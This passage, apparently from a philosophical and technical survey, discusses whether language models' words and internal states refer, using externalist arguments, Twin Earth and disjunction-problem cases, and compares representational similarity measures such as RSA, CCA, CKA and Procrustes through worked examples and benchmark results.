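Ostertag, in *Language Models and Externalism* (2025), objects that natural history can't play the role Mandelkern and Linzen give it, even for human speakers. He borrows an account of explanation from the philosopher Peter Lipton, on which a good explanation shows why one thing happened *rather than* another, so it must cite something that makes the difference between the two. Only people with untreated syphilis develop paresis, a disease of the brain, and only about one in ten of them do. Untreated syphilis therefore explains why John has paresis and his healthy neighbour doesn't, but not why John has it and another untreated patient doesn't.

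Natural history explains why "water" on Earth refers to H₂O rather than XYZ. People learned and used the word around H₂O, not XYZ. But Ostertag asks why the word refers to H₂O rather than oxygen. Every sample of H₂O contains oxygen, so any causal chain that leads back to H₂O also leads back to oxygen.

One repair he considers is that ordinary speakers defer to chemists, who use "water" only for pure samples of H₂O. But chemists also ask for glasses of drinking water. If we count only their scientific usage, we have to explain how everyone else defers to exactly those uses. Scientific usage also varies. Michael Weisberg points out that a chemist who wants more warm water for a bath will accept a normal mixture of isotopes, while one running an isotopically sensitive experiment may not.

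This is the qua problem that arose earlier with the echidna. A defender of Mandelkern and Linzen can reply that a model doesn't have to solve it afresh. People settled long ago, by whatever means, that "water" names a liquid and not an element, and the model takes over a word that already has a referent, just as Luke did. This reply is reasonable, but it needs an account of what taking over a word involves, and on Kripke's account it involves an intention. Ostertag accepts that models could in principle refer if they had referential intentions, or if reference didn't require deference, but he doubts that they have such intentions. So the two sides disagree more about what a borrower of words has to contribute than about the history of those words.

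### Whether words refer at all

Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, reject more of the externalist picture. As internalists, they think a word's meaning consists of instructions to systems in the speaker's mind. On their view, people use words to refer to things, but the words themselves don't refer. Luke's message and the ants' trail give a reader the same kind of data, but she treats them differently because she suspects that Luke meant something.

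They also think that externalism covers too few words. Perhaps "Peano" and "water" can be traced back to a man and a liquid, but it is hard to say what "democracy" or "love" could be traced back to except concepts. "Here" and "us" refer to something only when there is a speaker with a location and companions. This matters for comparing models because many of the concepts safety researchers want to find in them, such as deception, look more like democracy than water.

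Some of their other arguments are less persuasive. They ask whether a model trained on ant trails that accidentally spelled out English sentences would have any philosophical importance, even if it became as fluent as a model trained on Wikipedia, and they consider the answer obvious. But an externalist can agree that such a model's words wouldn't refer, because they would lack the right history. The example seems to support externalism, since the two models differ only in where their text came from.

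Baggio and Murphy want to keep evaluating what models produce. If a model's biography of Peano contains mistakes, we need to be able to say that those sentences are false, not only that some reader has interpreted them in a way that makes them false. They therefore propose that a model's text can be *about* electrons even if the model can't refer to electrons, in the sense that the text has the subject matter it would have had if a person had written it. This concession is enough for many practical purposes. But it makes the subject matter depend on how people use the word "electron", so two models with the same internal states could produce text about different things.

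### Externalism without human speakers

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, accept externalism but think that the existing versions are too closely modelled on human beings. Their main example is SmartCredit, an imaginary neural network that assesses loan applicants and classifies a woman called Lucie as high risk. Nobody pointed out the property of being high risk to SmartCredit, and SmartCredit has no intention to use a term as others use it. Cappelen and Dever suggest that training plays the role in a network's history that naming ceremonies play in ours. Programmers label past applicants "high risk" or "low risk" and adjust the network according to how well its outputs match the labels. On their account, the outputs express the property of being high risk because the programmers trained the network with that property as the target.

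Labelling errors make it hard to say exactly what a network represents. Suppose a programmer, Pat, mistakenly labels three reliable borrowers, A, B and C, as high risk. If the network represents what the labelled cases actually have in common, it represents being either high risk or one of A, B and C. If it represents what Pat meant by the label, it represents being high risk.

The scoring rule may matter too. Let Lᵢ be the probability of high risk that the network assigns to applicant *i*, and let Aᵢ be 1 if the label is "high risk" and 0 otherwise. Two common rules for *n* applicants are

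Brier score = (1/n) Σᵢ (Lᵢ − Aᵢ)²

log loss = −(1/n) Σᵢ [Aᵢ log Lᵢ + (1 − Aᵢ) log(1 − Lᵢ)]

Lower is better for both the Brier score and log loss, but log loss penalises confident mistakes much more. If the network lowers its probability for a high-risk applicant from 0.01 to 0.001, the Brier penalty rises by less than 2 per cent, while the log-loss penalty rises by half. Suppose the network tends to make confident mistakes about bitcoin speculators. A theory on which it represents the simplest property with a reliably low Brier score might imply that it represents being high risk, while the same theory with log loss might imply that it represents being either a bitcoin speculator or a high-risk applicant who isn't one.

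Cappelen and Dever suggest choosing whichever theory of reference would give us, the interpreters, the most knowledge. The choice could then depend on how many bitcoin speculators apply for loans and on what the bank does with the results. Interests also matter in Putnam's account, where they affect which properties count as important, but they have a much larger role here. The proposal also suits classifiers better than language models, since nobody labels which passages in a corpus are really about water. Mandelkern and Linzen think the standard externalist accounts look promising for language models without this reworking.

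### From output words to internal states

If one of these arguments succeeds, it shows that the word "water" in a model's output refers to water. But a direction in the model's twentieth layer is not a word, and no community has used it and nobody passed it on to the model. Cappelen and Dever deal with outputs and leave the content of internal states for later work.

In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) argues that language models fare poorly under theories of mental content but that their outputs are meaningful under theories of linguistic content. Theories of mental content explain how a perception or memory, for example, comes to be about the world, and they usually require more of the system itself. Theories of linguistic content explain how words and utterances get their meanings, and they can rely on a public language that exists before any particular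 speaker.

Grindrod mainly argues against a proposal by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, who set two conditions for an internal state to have content. The state must carry information about a thing through some causal link, and the system must have a function that involves the world. Text can supply the causal link, much as it links us to Aristotle, but the function is harder to find. During pre-training, the long first stage of training, a model learns only to predict missing words, and one can describe this task entirely in terms of relations between words. Grindrod points out that a model could do it equally well for an artificial language whose words referred to nothing.

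Coelho Mollo and Millière think that later training may supply the missing function, for instance when developers adjust a model using people's ratings of whether its answers are true. Grindrod finds it odd that a comparatively small adjustment should determine whether a model has content, given that pre-training accounts for most of what models can do. This objection is not decisive, since a small change can greatly affect what a thing is for. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) takes a more optimistic view, arguing from interpretability results that language models can meet the usual conditions on mental content, including those that appeal to function. It gives the example of models that represent the state of a game board because doing so helps them predict the next move.

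Many different states could help a network produce the word "water", including one that tracks thirst, one that tracks plumbing, and one that tracks the word's spelling. So although the word refers to water, a direction that helps produce it may be about something else. Something other than the word's reference has to determine which states are about the liquid.

### Identical models on Earth and Twin Earth

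The following case applies Putnam's thought experiment to neural networks. Suppose that by 1750 the people of Earth and Twin Earth have written exactly the same texts, letter for letter. Neither corpus mentions chemical composition, because nobody knows it. Engineers on each planet later train a language model on their own planet's corpus, using the same architecture, the same random starting weights and the same order of documents. Let D be the text, s everything else that affects training, and T the training procedure. The final weights are θ = T(D, s), and since D and s are the same on both planets,

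θ_Earth = θ_Twin, so h_Earth(x) = h_Twin(x) for every input x and every layer.

Here h(x) stands for the model's activations for x. The two models' activations and weights match exactly, and every intervention has the same effect on both. If an engineer mixed up the hard drives holding the models, she could not tell which was which by examining the files.

If externalism holds for models, however, "water" in one model's output refers to H₂O and in the other's to XYZ, because the people who wrote the two corpora were writing about different liquids. No function of weights and activations would then determine what a model refers to, so even a better similarity measure couldn't detect the difference. In one respect this case is cleaner than Putnam's original, because two model files can be identical to the last bit, while his two Oscars couldn't be exact physical copies.

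There are two main ways to resist this conclusion. Baggio and Murphy could deny that either model's words refer, although on their proposal the two models' texts would still be about different liquids. Researchers could instead compare only **narrow content**, which depends on a system's internal states and not on its environment. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies Twin Earth to AI systems in a similar way and suggests narrow content as one option for interpretability researchers. The twin models share all their narrow content, so a perfect match would be the correct result. To find out whether the models refer to the same thing, a researcher would still have to look at where their data came from.

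In practice, differences in reference usually lead to differences in text. For example, "robin" refers to different birds in Britain and America, and British and American writers describe the birds differently. Real models also learn from text written on a single planet. The thought experiment shows that a perfect match doesn't guarantee shared reference, but it doesn't show that matches without shared reference are common.

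### Exchanging elms and beeches

A second application of Putnam uses the trees that he couldn't tell apart. Imagine a community that has always called elms "beeches" and beeches "elms", and that otherwise writes exactly what we write. Its corpus is ours with the two words exchanged throughout. Model A learns from our corpus and model B from theirs. To keep everything else equal, assume that each word is a single token, and give B the same starting weights as A except that the entries for the two tokens have changed places. Training then proceeds in step. If π(x) is the sentence x with the two words exchanged, the finished models satisfy

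h_B(π(x)) = h_A(x) for every sentence x.

Whether A and B match depends on which sentences we pair. Suppose we measure how close each of two sentences about trees is to a third, "Beetles carry the fungus", which mentions neither tree. In A's corpus, fungus-carrying beetles come up more often with elms. The table gives invented cosines, which are higher when two sets of activations point in more similar directions.

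| Sentence | Cosine with the beetle sentence in A | Cosine with the beetle sentence in B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "The elm is sick" | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| "The beech is sick" | 0.6 | 0.8 |

If we pair inputs by spelling, we compare the numbers within each row, and they differ for both trees. If we pair inputs by referent, we compare A's "elm" with B's "beech", and the numbers match exactly. The size of the difference when we pair by spelling depends on how well A distinguishes the trees. A model that, like Putnam, could not tell them apart would match B under either pairing.

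A researcher who compares two models must first decide which inputs correspond. When she gives both models the same sentences, she assumes that the same words refer to the same things. When she compares an English model with a German one, she has to pair "beech" with *Buche*, and when she compares a language model with a vision model, she has to pair captions with photographs. A high score then means that the models arrange these inputs alike, provided that the inputs correspond. It isn't independent evidence that the models refer to the same things, because she assumed this when she chose the pairs.

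She could instead search for the pairing that gives the best match. This would correctly pair A's "elm" with B's "beech". But it would also pair the twin models' uses of "water", so it treats structural similarity as enough to show that two words refer to the same thing. This may not matter much when comparing whole models, since two wrongly paired words among thousands will barely change the result, but it matters a great deal for a claim about one particular concept.

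Even pairing concepts by referent can be unclear. Suppose no community uses "beech" for elms, and an engineer has swapped the words "elm" and "beech" in the ordinary English corpus used to train model B. The people who wrote B's "beech" sentences were writing about elms. But the word "beech" has a long history of referring to beeches, and B's users will read it that way. The word's natural history supports both readings, and Mandelkern and Linzen's account gives no way to choose between them. In the preprint of their paper, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) accept that when a model learns from many speech communities, what its words refer to may be quite indeterminate, and that this is true of people to a lesser extent.

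### Water, or anything that looks like water

A feature in a model might be active when the input concerns water, and sometimes when it concerns a glass of gin. The feature may represent water, in which case activating on gin is an error, or it may represent water-or-gin, or clear liquids in general, in which case there is no error. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the **disjunction problem**. In his example, a horse seen in bad light causes the same brain state that dogs normally cause. If a state means whatever causes it, this one means "dog or horse in bad light", so it can never misrepresent its cause.

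More data on when the feature is active won't solve the problem, because the hypotheses predict the same activity and differ on which cases are errors. It is similarly hard to tell whether a brain state represents a dog, the light the dog reflects or the image on the retina, since the dog affects the brain only through the light and the image.

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, use this problem to argue against claims that models' representations converge. Their main target is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a 2024 proposal by Minyoung Huh and colleagues that models represent inputs more similarly as they improve, because they all approximate one underlying reality. The evidence for it comes from comparing kernels. A model's kernel K(xᵢ, xⱼ) gives the similarity of its activations for the inputs xᵢ and xⱼ, and two models are aligned if their kernels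 assign similar values to the same pairs of inputs. Landau and Keren argue that alignment can't show what the models represent. If two models both respond to water and to anything that looks like it, their kernels can agree perfectly, and we still won't know whether either model represents water, even if a third model agrees with them.

Landau and Keren's objection applies only to the claim that the models represent reality. They accept engineers calling activations "representations", and they acknowledge a more modest reading of the hypothesis, on which models converge on a shared statistical model of whatever produces their data. They also cite a finding by Gröger and colleagues that much of the reported alignment disappears after a correction for chance similarity in large models, and they suggest that this is the disjunction problem occurring in practice. But the disjunction problem is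 separate from chance similarity, because it would remain even if the alignment were perfect and entirely real.

Cappelen and Dever describe a version of the problem that researchers can observe. A network that seems to detect stop signs may instead respond to some complicated property of pixels that nearly all the stop signs in its training set happened to share. Small changes to an image that a person wouldn't notice can then make the network miss a stop sign. Calling this a misclassification assumes that the network was detecting stop signs in the first place. They add that two networks trained on the same data can classify some new cases differently, which shows that they are detecting different properties. Those properties could be radically different even if nearly every case tested so far has had both or neither.

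### Content from use

Many philosophers respond to the disjunction problem by considering what a state is for as well as what causes it. On **teleosemantic** theories, which Ruth Millikan did much to develop, a state represents whatever its history has given it the function of representing. A frog that shoots its tongue at a speck of dirt has made a mistake, because the system that controls its tongue evolved to catch flies. Mistakes are possible because only some of a state's causes fit its function.

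Natural selection may not determine precisely enough what an animal's states represent. Grindrod describes the frog as misrepresenting dirt as a fly. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* cites Karen Neander's different view that the corresponding states in toads respond to things that are small, dark and moving. If so, a moving speck of dirt fits the content. Small, dark, moving things were usually food where these animals evolved, so it is hard to choose between the two descriptions using natural selection alone.

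A theory that depends on history also has to deal with Swampman, the philosopher Donald Davidson's example of a molecule-for-molecule copy of a human being that lightning accidentally creates in a swamp. On the classical theory, Swampman's thoughts are about nothing because he has no evolutionary past. Landau and Keren favour Nicholas Shea's response that Swampman's thoughts have no settled content at first, but acquire it as he interacts with his surroundings, learns from feedback and develops stable ways of acting that work. If learning can provide functions, a trained network can have them without having evolved.

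Landau and Keren conclude that researchers should ask what a state contributes to a particular task and which later parts of the system use it. For example, a feature might be active for both water and gin. In a robot that uses the feature to choose which liquid to pour on a campfire, it leads to success with water and failure with gin. The feature's connection with water explains the robot's successes, so water is a good candidate for its content. In a robot that mops up spills, the same feature leads to success with either liquid, so "clear liquid" is the better candidate. Two robots could therefore have identical features and matching kernels even though their features represent different things.

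Researchers can test this by intervening on a feature, tracing which components depend on it, and seeing which errors follow. It is harder to apply to a language model that has only been pre-trained. If the model's task is to predict words, a feature that is active for "water" may succeed by tracking how people write about water, which leaves open whether the feature is about the liquid or the writing. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) takes a different view of use, on which truth and reference are parts of the practice of using language, not relations to something outside it. On this view, the question about the liquid does not arise, and the models on Earth and Twin Earth do not differ in reference.

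Task-based theories differ on whether those twin models have the same content. If content depends only on what a state does inside the system, the twins share it. If it depends on the surroundings in which training or use made the state successful, one model's state may be about H₂O and the other's about XYZ. A researcher would then have to study those surroundings as well as the network.

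## Comparing the geometry of whole representations

Neuron 512 in one model doesn't correspond to neuron 512 in another, so comparing two models requires a property that stays the same when the axes change, such as the distances between activations. Philosophers argued in the 1980s and 1990s about whether concepts consist of relations of distance, and researchers have since built many similarity measures on the same idea.

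### State-space semantics and the colour networks

In 1989 the philosopher Paul Churchland argued that what a state of a neural network represents depends on its position in the space of possible activations. Two states are similar in content if they lie close together. This view, **state-space semantics**, explains why people largely agree about which things are alike, recognise a word faster after a related word, and find some members of a category more typical than others.

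Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in 1992 that positions in two spaces are comparable only if the spaces have the same dimensions, and that for Churchland's purposes the dimensions must also *mean* the same in both. But then the theory has to assume the sameness of meaning it is meant to explain. They also argued that the view leads to **semantic holism**, on which the content of each of a person's thoughts depends on the content of all the others. What someone means by "that's a dog" would depend on what they mean by "that's a lightbulb". Since no two people think all the same things, no two people would share any thought, and it would be hard to see how anyone communicates or learns a language.

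Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, accepted that content depends on relations but argued that nobody has to identify the dimensions first. They proposed that points in two spaces represent the same thing if they have the same distance relations to the other points in their own space. A researcher labels each point with the input that produced it, measures the distance between every pair of points in each network, and calculates the correlation between the two lists of distances. With *m* inputs, each list has m(m − 1)/2 entries, however many neurons the networks have.

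Laakso and Cottrell tried this on small networks that sorted 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. The inputs were measurements of light at different wavelengths, which they encoded in different ways, as if for species with different sense organs. One encoding used decimals, one binary digits, and one bumps of activity across five units. A fourth replaced these measurements with the sample's serial number in a list grouped by colour. For each encoding, they trained five networks with three hidden neurons each, from different random starting weights.

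Distances in networks trained on the same encoding correlated above 0.87. Across the first three encodings, the correlations still exceeded 0.8, although the binary inputs correlated with the other two sets at only about 0.6. The networks trained on serial numbers matched the others somewhat less well. In a further experiment, networks with 3 to 10 hidden neurons, all trained on the decimal encoding, correlated on average at 0.934 with one another but only 0.232 with their inputs, so they hadn't simply copied the geometry of the inputs.

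These results show that researchers can compare spaces with different numbers of dimensions. They are weaker evidence that networks tend to arrive at the same concepts, because all of these networks learned to give the same five labels. A network that labels samples well will usually bring those with the same label together, which by itself raises the correlation. Even with shared labels, networks trained on measurements and networks trained on serial numbers correlated at only about 0.3 in the further experiment. Laakso and Cottrell thought this was probably due to shorter training.

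### Holism and the choice of respects

In *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, Fodor and Lepore (1999) replied that the method compares the wrong spaces. The dimensions of a neural space are neurons, whereas the dimensions of a semantic space are properties that a thinker takes things to have, such as being heavy. They deny that the method even matches brain states across creatures with different numbers of neurons. Even if it did, it would take a further argument to show that the matched states have the same content.

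For example, suppose Ann and Ben put rocks in the same place on three dimensions, from hard to soft, black to white, and heavy to light. Ann's space also has a dimension for animacy, and she believes that rocks are more animate than turtles. Fodor and Lepore doubt that Ann and Ben have similar concepts of a rock. In a milder case, two people's concepts of Nebraska differ only because one has a view about how far it is from Guadalajara and the other has never heard of Guadalajara. Philosophers call such beliefs collateral information. Setting it aside would require separating the beliefs that make up a concept from those that merely involve it, and Fodor and Lepore deny that anyone can do this in a principled way. *Connectionist Semantics and the Collateral Information Challenge* argues that Laakso and Cottrell's simulations don't help Churchland with this problem.

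The distance method could register Ann's odd belief about rocks. If her activations reflect it, her distances between rocks and other things will differ from Ben's, and the correlation will fall. But the method doesn't specify how far it has to fall before she and Ben have different concepts.

A graded measure avoids the worst consequence of holism, because it allows two models to share a great deal without sharing everything. Moving one of the 627 colour samples changes its distances to the other 626, which are about 0.3 per cent of all 196,251 distances. A strict holist would say that every content in the network has changed, but a small move would hardly affect the correlation.

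Fodor and Lepore, however, think that similarity can't replace identity, because things that are similar in some respects can differ in others that matter. A landscape with a tiger in it can look very like one without. Likewise, two language models might have a similarity score near 1 and still differ greatly in how they represent deception. Similarity of content doesn't guarantee the same reference either. Being in a coma on one's deathbed is rather like being dead, but "he is dead" is false of a man in such a coma.

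### What each measure leaves unchanged

Suppose a researcher has paired *n* inputs to model A with *n* inputs to model B. Let X be the table of model A's activations, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron, and let Y be the same for model B. She subtracts each column's mean from its entries. For any table M, ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A measure's **invariance** is the set of changes to X or Y that leave its value the same.

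**Representational similarity analysis (RSA)** comes from neuroscience, where researchers often can't say which unit of a model corresponds to which recorded cell or patch of a brain scan. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational Similarity Analysis*, avoided the problem by comparing tables of dissimilarities. Let D_X(i, j) be the dissimilarity between model A's activations for inputs *i* and *j*. Then

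RSA(X, Y) = correlation of D_X(i, j) with D_Y(i, j) over all pairs i < j

If D is ordinary distance, this is Laakso and Cottrell's method. Rotating, reflecting or shifting a space, or multiplying all its distances by the same number, doesn't change the score. Other versions replace distance with one minus the correlation between two patterns of activation. Computing that correlation involves subtracting each pattern's average over neurons. A rotation can change that average, so some rotations can change the score in these versions.

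**Canonical correlation analysis (CCA)** looks for weighted sums of neurons that vary together. The first canonical correlation is the highest correlation that any weighted sum of A's neurons can have with any weighted sum of B's:

ρ₁ = max corr(Xw, Yv), over all weights w and v

The next, ρ₂, is the highest correlation available to sums that are uncorrelated with those already chosen, and so on. If the smaller model has *p* neurons, one common score is

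CCA(X, Y) = (ρ₁² + ρ₂² + … + ρₚ²) / p

Since the weights can be anything, no invertible linear transformation of the space changes the score, even one that stretches or skews it. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) describes an argument for ignoring such transformations. If the next layer multiplies the activations X by weights W, then replacing X with XA and W with A⁻¹W, for any invertible matrix A, leaves the network's computation unchanged.

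**Singular vector CCA (SVCCA)** discards the directions in which the activations vary least, keeping enough to explain a fixed share of the variance, and then applies CCA to the directions it kept. This makes the result less sensitive to noise, but *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) points out that SVCCA loses the full invariance of CCA, because stretching a space can change which directions are kept.

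**Procrustes distance** measures how far apart two sets of points remain after the best possible rotation:

Procrustes(X, Y) = min ‖X − YQ‖, over all rotations and reflections Q

A perfect match has a distance of 0. If one model has fewer neurons, the researcher adds columns of zeros to its table. Researchers often also rescale both tables first so that ‖X‖ = ‖Y‖ = 1, because otherwise doubling all of one model's activations changes the distance.

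**Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA)** is probably the measure that readers of this literature will meet most often:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

The numerator of CKA is the sum of the squared dot products between each neuron in A and each neuron in B. Kornblith and colleagues show that comparing inputs gives the same number. The table XXᵀ contains the dot product of every pair of inputs in model A, and YYᵀ contains the same for model B. Multiplying these tables entry by entry and summing the results also gives ‖YᵀX‖². CKA is therefore the cosine similarity between the two tables. It stays the same when a representation is rotated or uniformly scaled, but can change when one axis is stretched.

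**Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap** uses much less information. Let N_A(i) be the *k* inputs whose activations in model A are nearest to those for input *i*, and N_B(i) the same for model B. Then

overlap = (1 / nk) Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)|

An overlap of 0.3 with k = 10 means that, on average, three of an input's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both models. The score depends only on the order of distances from each input, so it doesn't change under rotation, uniform scaling, or any distortion that preserves this order.

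### Four points, rotated and stretched

Suppose a model has two neurons, and its activations on four inputs are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), which form a square. If we rotate the square by 45 degrees, each new neuron responds to a mixture of what the old neurons responded to, and its correlation with each of them has a magnitude of only 0.71. Matching neurons one by one would give a poor match, but the shape is the same, so CKA between the original and rotated activations is 1.

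Now return to the original square and stretch the first axis threefold, so that the points become (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Here YᵀX has 6 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. XᵀX has 2 and 2 on its diagonal, and YᵀY has 18 and 2. So

CKA = (6² + 2²) / (√(2² + 2²) · √(18² + 2²)) = 40 / 51.2 ≈ 0.78

The other measures give very different results for the same stretch.

| Measure | After rotating | After stretching |
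| --- | --- | --- |
| CCA | 1 | 1 |
| CKA | 1 | 0.78 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 2 | 1 | 0.75 |
| RSA with ordinary distances | 1 | 0.32 |
| Procrustes distance after rescaling (0 is a perfect match) | 0 | 0.46 |

These numbers are on different scales. Each input here has only three possible neighbours, so the expected overlap between two random sets of neighbours is 2/3, and 0.75 is only slightly above chance.

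Whether the stretched square is the same representation as the original depends on whether relative scale matters. One reason to count them as the same is that the next layer can undo the stretch exactly. Kornblith and colleagues think scale matters because training is sensitive to it. In the simplest linear case, gradient descent learns fastest along the directions in which the inputs vary most. Networks trained from different random weights also tend to agree about their largest directions of variation, which would be odd if scale were arbitrary. In their tests, CKA could identify corresponding layers in networks trained from different starting weights, unlike the older measures. This is good evidence that scale reflects how a network was trained, but it doesn't show that two networks with different scales compute different things.

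SVCCA can change even more abruptly. Suppose one model stretches the first axis of the square threefold and another stretches the second. CCA between them is 1. But the stretched axis accounts for 90 per cent of the variance in each model, so if SVCCA keeps just enough directions to explain 90 per cent, it keeps only that axis. The axes kept from the two models are uncorrelated, so SVCCA is 0.

### How the scores mislead

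**Too few inputs** can make any two models look identical. Kornblith and colleagues prove that a measure with the full invariance of CCA can't distinguish two representations when each has at least as many independent directions as there are inputs, because a weighted sum of neurons can then reproduce any pattern of values across the inputs. Once each neuron has a mean of zero, any two models with two neurons each have a CCA of 1 on three inputs, unless one model's neurons duplicate each other. Language models have thousands of neurons per layer, so a few hundred sentences are far too few for CCA.

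CKA is biased in the same direction, as *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) explains, but it doesn't break down completely. If X and Y each contain independent random numbers for *n* inputs and *p* neurons, CKA is roughly p / (p + n). With 1,000 neurons and 100 inputs, two models full of noise would score about 0.91. With 10,000 inputs, they would score about 0.09. Researchers can use corrected versions of CKA, and they can also compare a score with the one expected by chance.

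**A few high-variance directions** can determine most of a CKA score. Let λᵢ be the variance of A along its *i*th principal direction (the directions in which its activations vary most, in order), with μⱼ the same for B, and let cᵢⱼ be the correlation between the two. Up to a constant that cancels, Kornblith and colleagues' formula becomes

CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢ μⱼ cᵢⱼ² / (√Σᵢ λᵢ² · √Σⱼ μⱼ²)

Suppose two models each have 21 principal directions. One direction, with a variance of 10, matches perfectly across the models, and the other 20, each with a variance of 1, are unrelated. CKA is 100/120, or about 0.83, whereas CCA is 1/21, or about 0.05. If water depends on one of the 20 smaller directions, the models represent it differently despite the high CKA. CCA has the opposite weakness, because it counts a tiny direction that may be noise as heavily as the largest one.

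Neighbour overlap is less exposed to this problem, but a single outlier can spoil it. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) describes how an outlier can enter the nearest-neighbour lists of almost every other input and push out their real neighbours. In its experiment, disturbing one point could bring the overlap close to zero. The overlap also depends on *k*, the number of neighbours compared. If *k* stays at ten while the sample grows from 1,000 inputs to 100,000, the comparison narrows from the nearest 1 per cent of inputs to the nearest 0.01 per cent, and so tests for agreement at a finer scale.

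**Measures also disagree** because some kinds of agreement are stronger than others. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) arranges these kinds in a partial order. Two models that agree on all distances, up to a uniform scale, also agree on the order of those distances, and models that agree on the order have the same nearest neighbours. The converse doesn't hold. For example, a nonlinear change to the distances that preserves their order leaves every list of neighbours the same but lowers CKA. Shi and colleagues also consider the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that joins all the inputs with the least total length. Neither agreement on neighbours nor agreement on this tree guarantees the other.

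These implications concern exact agreement, which trained models never reach, but some approximate relations also hold. For example, *Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows that a high linear CKA implies a high similarity on a scaled version of Procrustes. But two papers that both report "CKA" may have measured different things. *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field* (2024) found that versions of CKA give different outputs on the same data, depending on the kernel, the estimator and how the score is reported. Some versions report an angle instead of a cosine, so the stretched square could have a CKA of 0.78 or 39 degrees.

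Even with these corrections, a high score would not be evidence of a shared mechanism. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that researchers have wrongly inferred mechanisms from RSA, and that this may explain some of the contradictory findings about whether networks process images as primates do. The idle neuron in the XOR example shows how easily this mistake can happen, since it changed the network's geometry without affecting what the network did.

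### Testing the measures against known differences

It is hard to say which similarity measure is right if no one knows how similar two models are. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) therefore tests measures on collections of models built so that some differences are known in advance. The benchmark has six tests and covers 24 measures, 14 architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs (networks of linked items, such as papers that cite one another).

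Two of the tests use models that differ only in their random seed, to see whether pairs with less similar representations also differ more in accuracy or in their individual predictions. Three tests use groups of models that Klabunde and colleagues deliberately trained differently. In one, some groups learned correct labels and others partly or wholly random ones. In another, the training data contained an artificial clue to the right answer, which was more reliable for some groups than for others. In the third, the groups differed in how much their training data had been altered to make the models robust. In all three, a good measure should rate pairs from the same group as more similar than pairs from different groups. The sixth test checks whether the measure rates neighbouring layers of a network as more similar than distant ones.

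No measure did well in all three domains. CKA, for example, ranked first for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs. The table gives some of the results for a language model, BERT, which classified film reviews, and a vision model, ResNet18, which classified photographs. "Predictions" is the correlation between differences in representation and differences in output. "Clues" measures how well the measure separated models that had learned to rely on the artificial clue to different degrees, with 1 for perfect separation. Jaccard similarity is similar to neighbour overlap, but divides the number of shared neighbours by the number that appear in either list.

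| Measure | Predictions, language | Predictions, vision | Clues, language | Clues, vision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SVCCA | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| Procrustes | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| CKA | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| RSA | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| Jaccard | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 1.00 |

The test with clues is the closest of the six to a question about concepts, because it checks whether two models sort the same inputs by different properties. Four of these five measures scored perfectly for the vision model, but none of the 24 measures scored above 0.64 for the language model. So a high CKA between two language models is poor evidence that they rely on the same properties of the text, even though CKA was the best measure for language overall.

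Small differences in the prediction columns probably mean little, because each correlation rests on the 45 possible pairs of ten models, as *From Layers to Networks* (2026) notes in its own use of the benchmark. Klabunde and colleagues looked only at the last hidden layer, except in the test that compares layers, and they acknowledge that two models in the same group might have learned to do the task in different ways. The benchmark still shows that the choice of measure, and even the preprocessing, can decide the result. Two of the versions of Procrustes that they tested differ only in whether they rescale the tables first, but they responded to noticeably different properties of the models.

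### Which transformations, and on which inputs?

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue that a claim about representations is incomplete until we specify which changes merely redescribe a representation. They specify these changes with a **group**, a set of transformations that can be combined and undone. A group acts on a representation by transforming its activations, and two representations are equivalent if some transformation in the group turns one into the other.

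They consider three groups, each of which contains the one before:

- Isometries rotate, reflect or shift the space, and preserve all distances.
- Similarities can also rescale the whole space, and preserve angles and the ratios between distances.
- Affine transformations can also stretch and skew it, and preserve which points lie on a common line.

The stretched square is therefore equivalent to the original under affine transformations but not under similarities. CCA is invariant under affine transformations, CKA and neighbour overlap under similarities, and Procrustes distance without rescaling under isometries. A researcher must also say what she is comparing (such as a direction or a table of similarities), how she obtained it, and what she claims about it. Every step of the procedure must respect the chosen group of transformations. SVCCA fails to do so for affine transformations because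 it discards directions before applying CCA.

Yao and colleagues apply this to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the proposal that models come to represent inputs more similarly as they improve. They say that the hypothesis doesn't specify the group of allowed transformations, and that its truth depends on which group is chosen. If any invertible linear transformation is allowed and there are few inputs, convergence is almost trivial. If only isometries are allowed, models with different widths and training objectives would have to agree on absolute distances, which they generally can't do. Most published tests allow roughly the group of similarity transformations.

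The claim also has to be limited to particular inputs, since two models can agree on one collection and differ on another. According to *Contravariance Theory*, CKA establishes agreement only on the sampled inputs unless those inputs determine everything else about the task. A high score on sentences about water from cookery books, for example, doesn't show whether the models also agree about water in chemistry. Some measures depend more on the sample than others. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) compared linear CKA with a version that gives more weight to small distances. The second version's scores varied slightly more between random samples of images, even though its samples were larger (30,000 images rather than 10,000).

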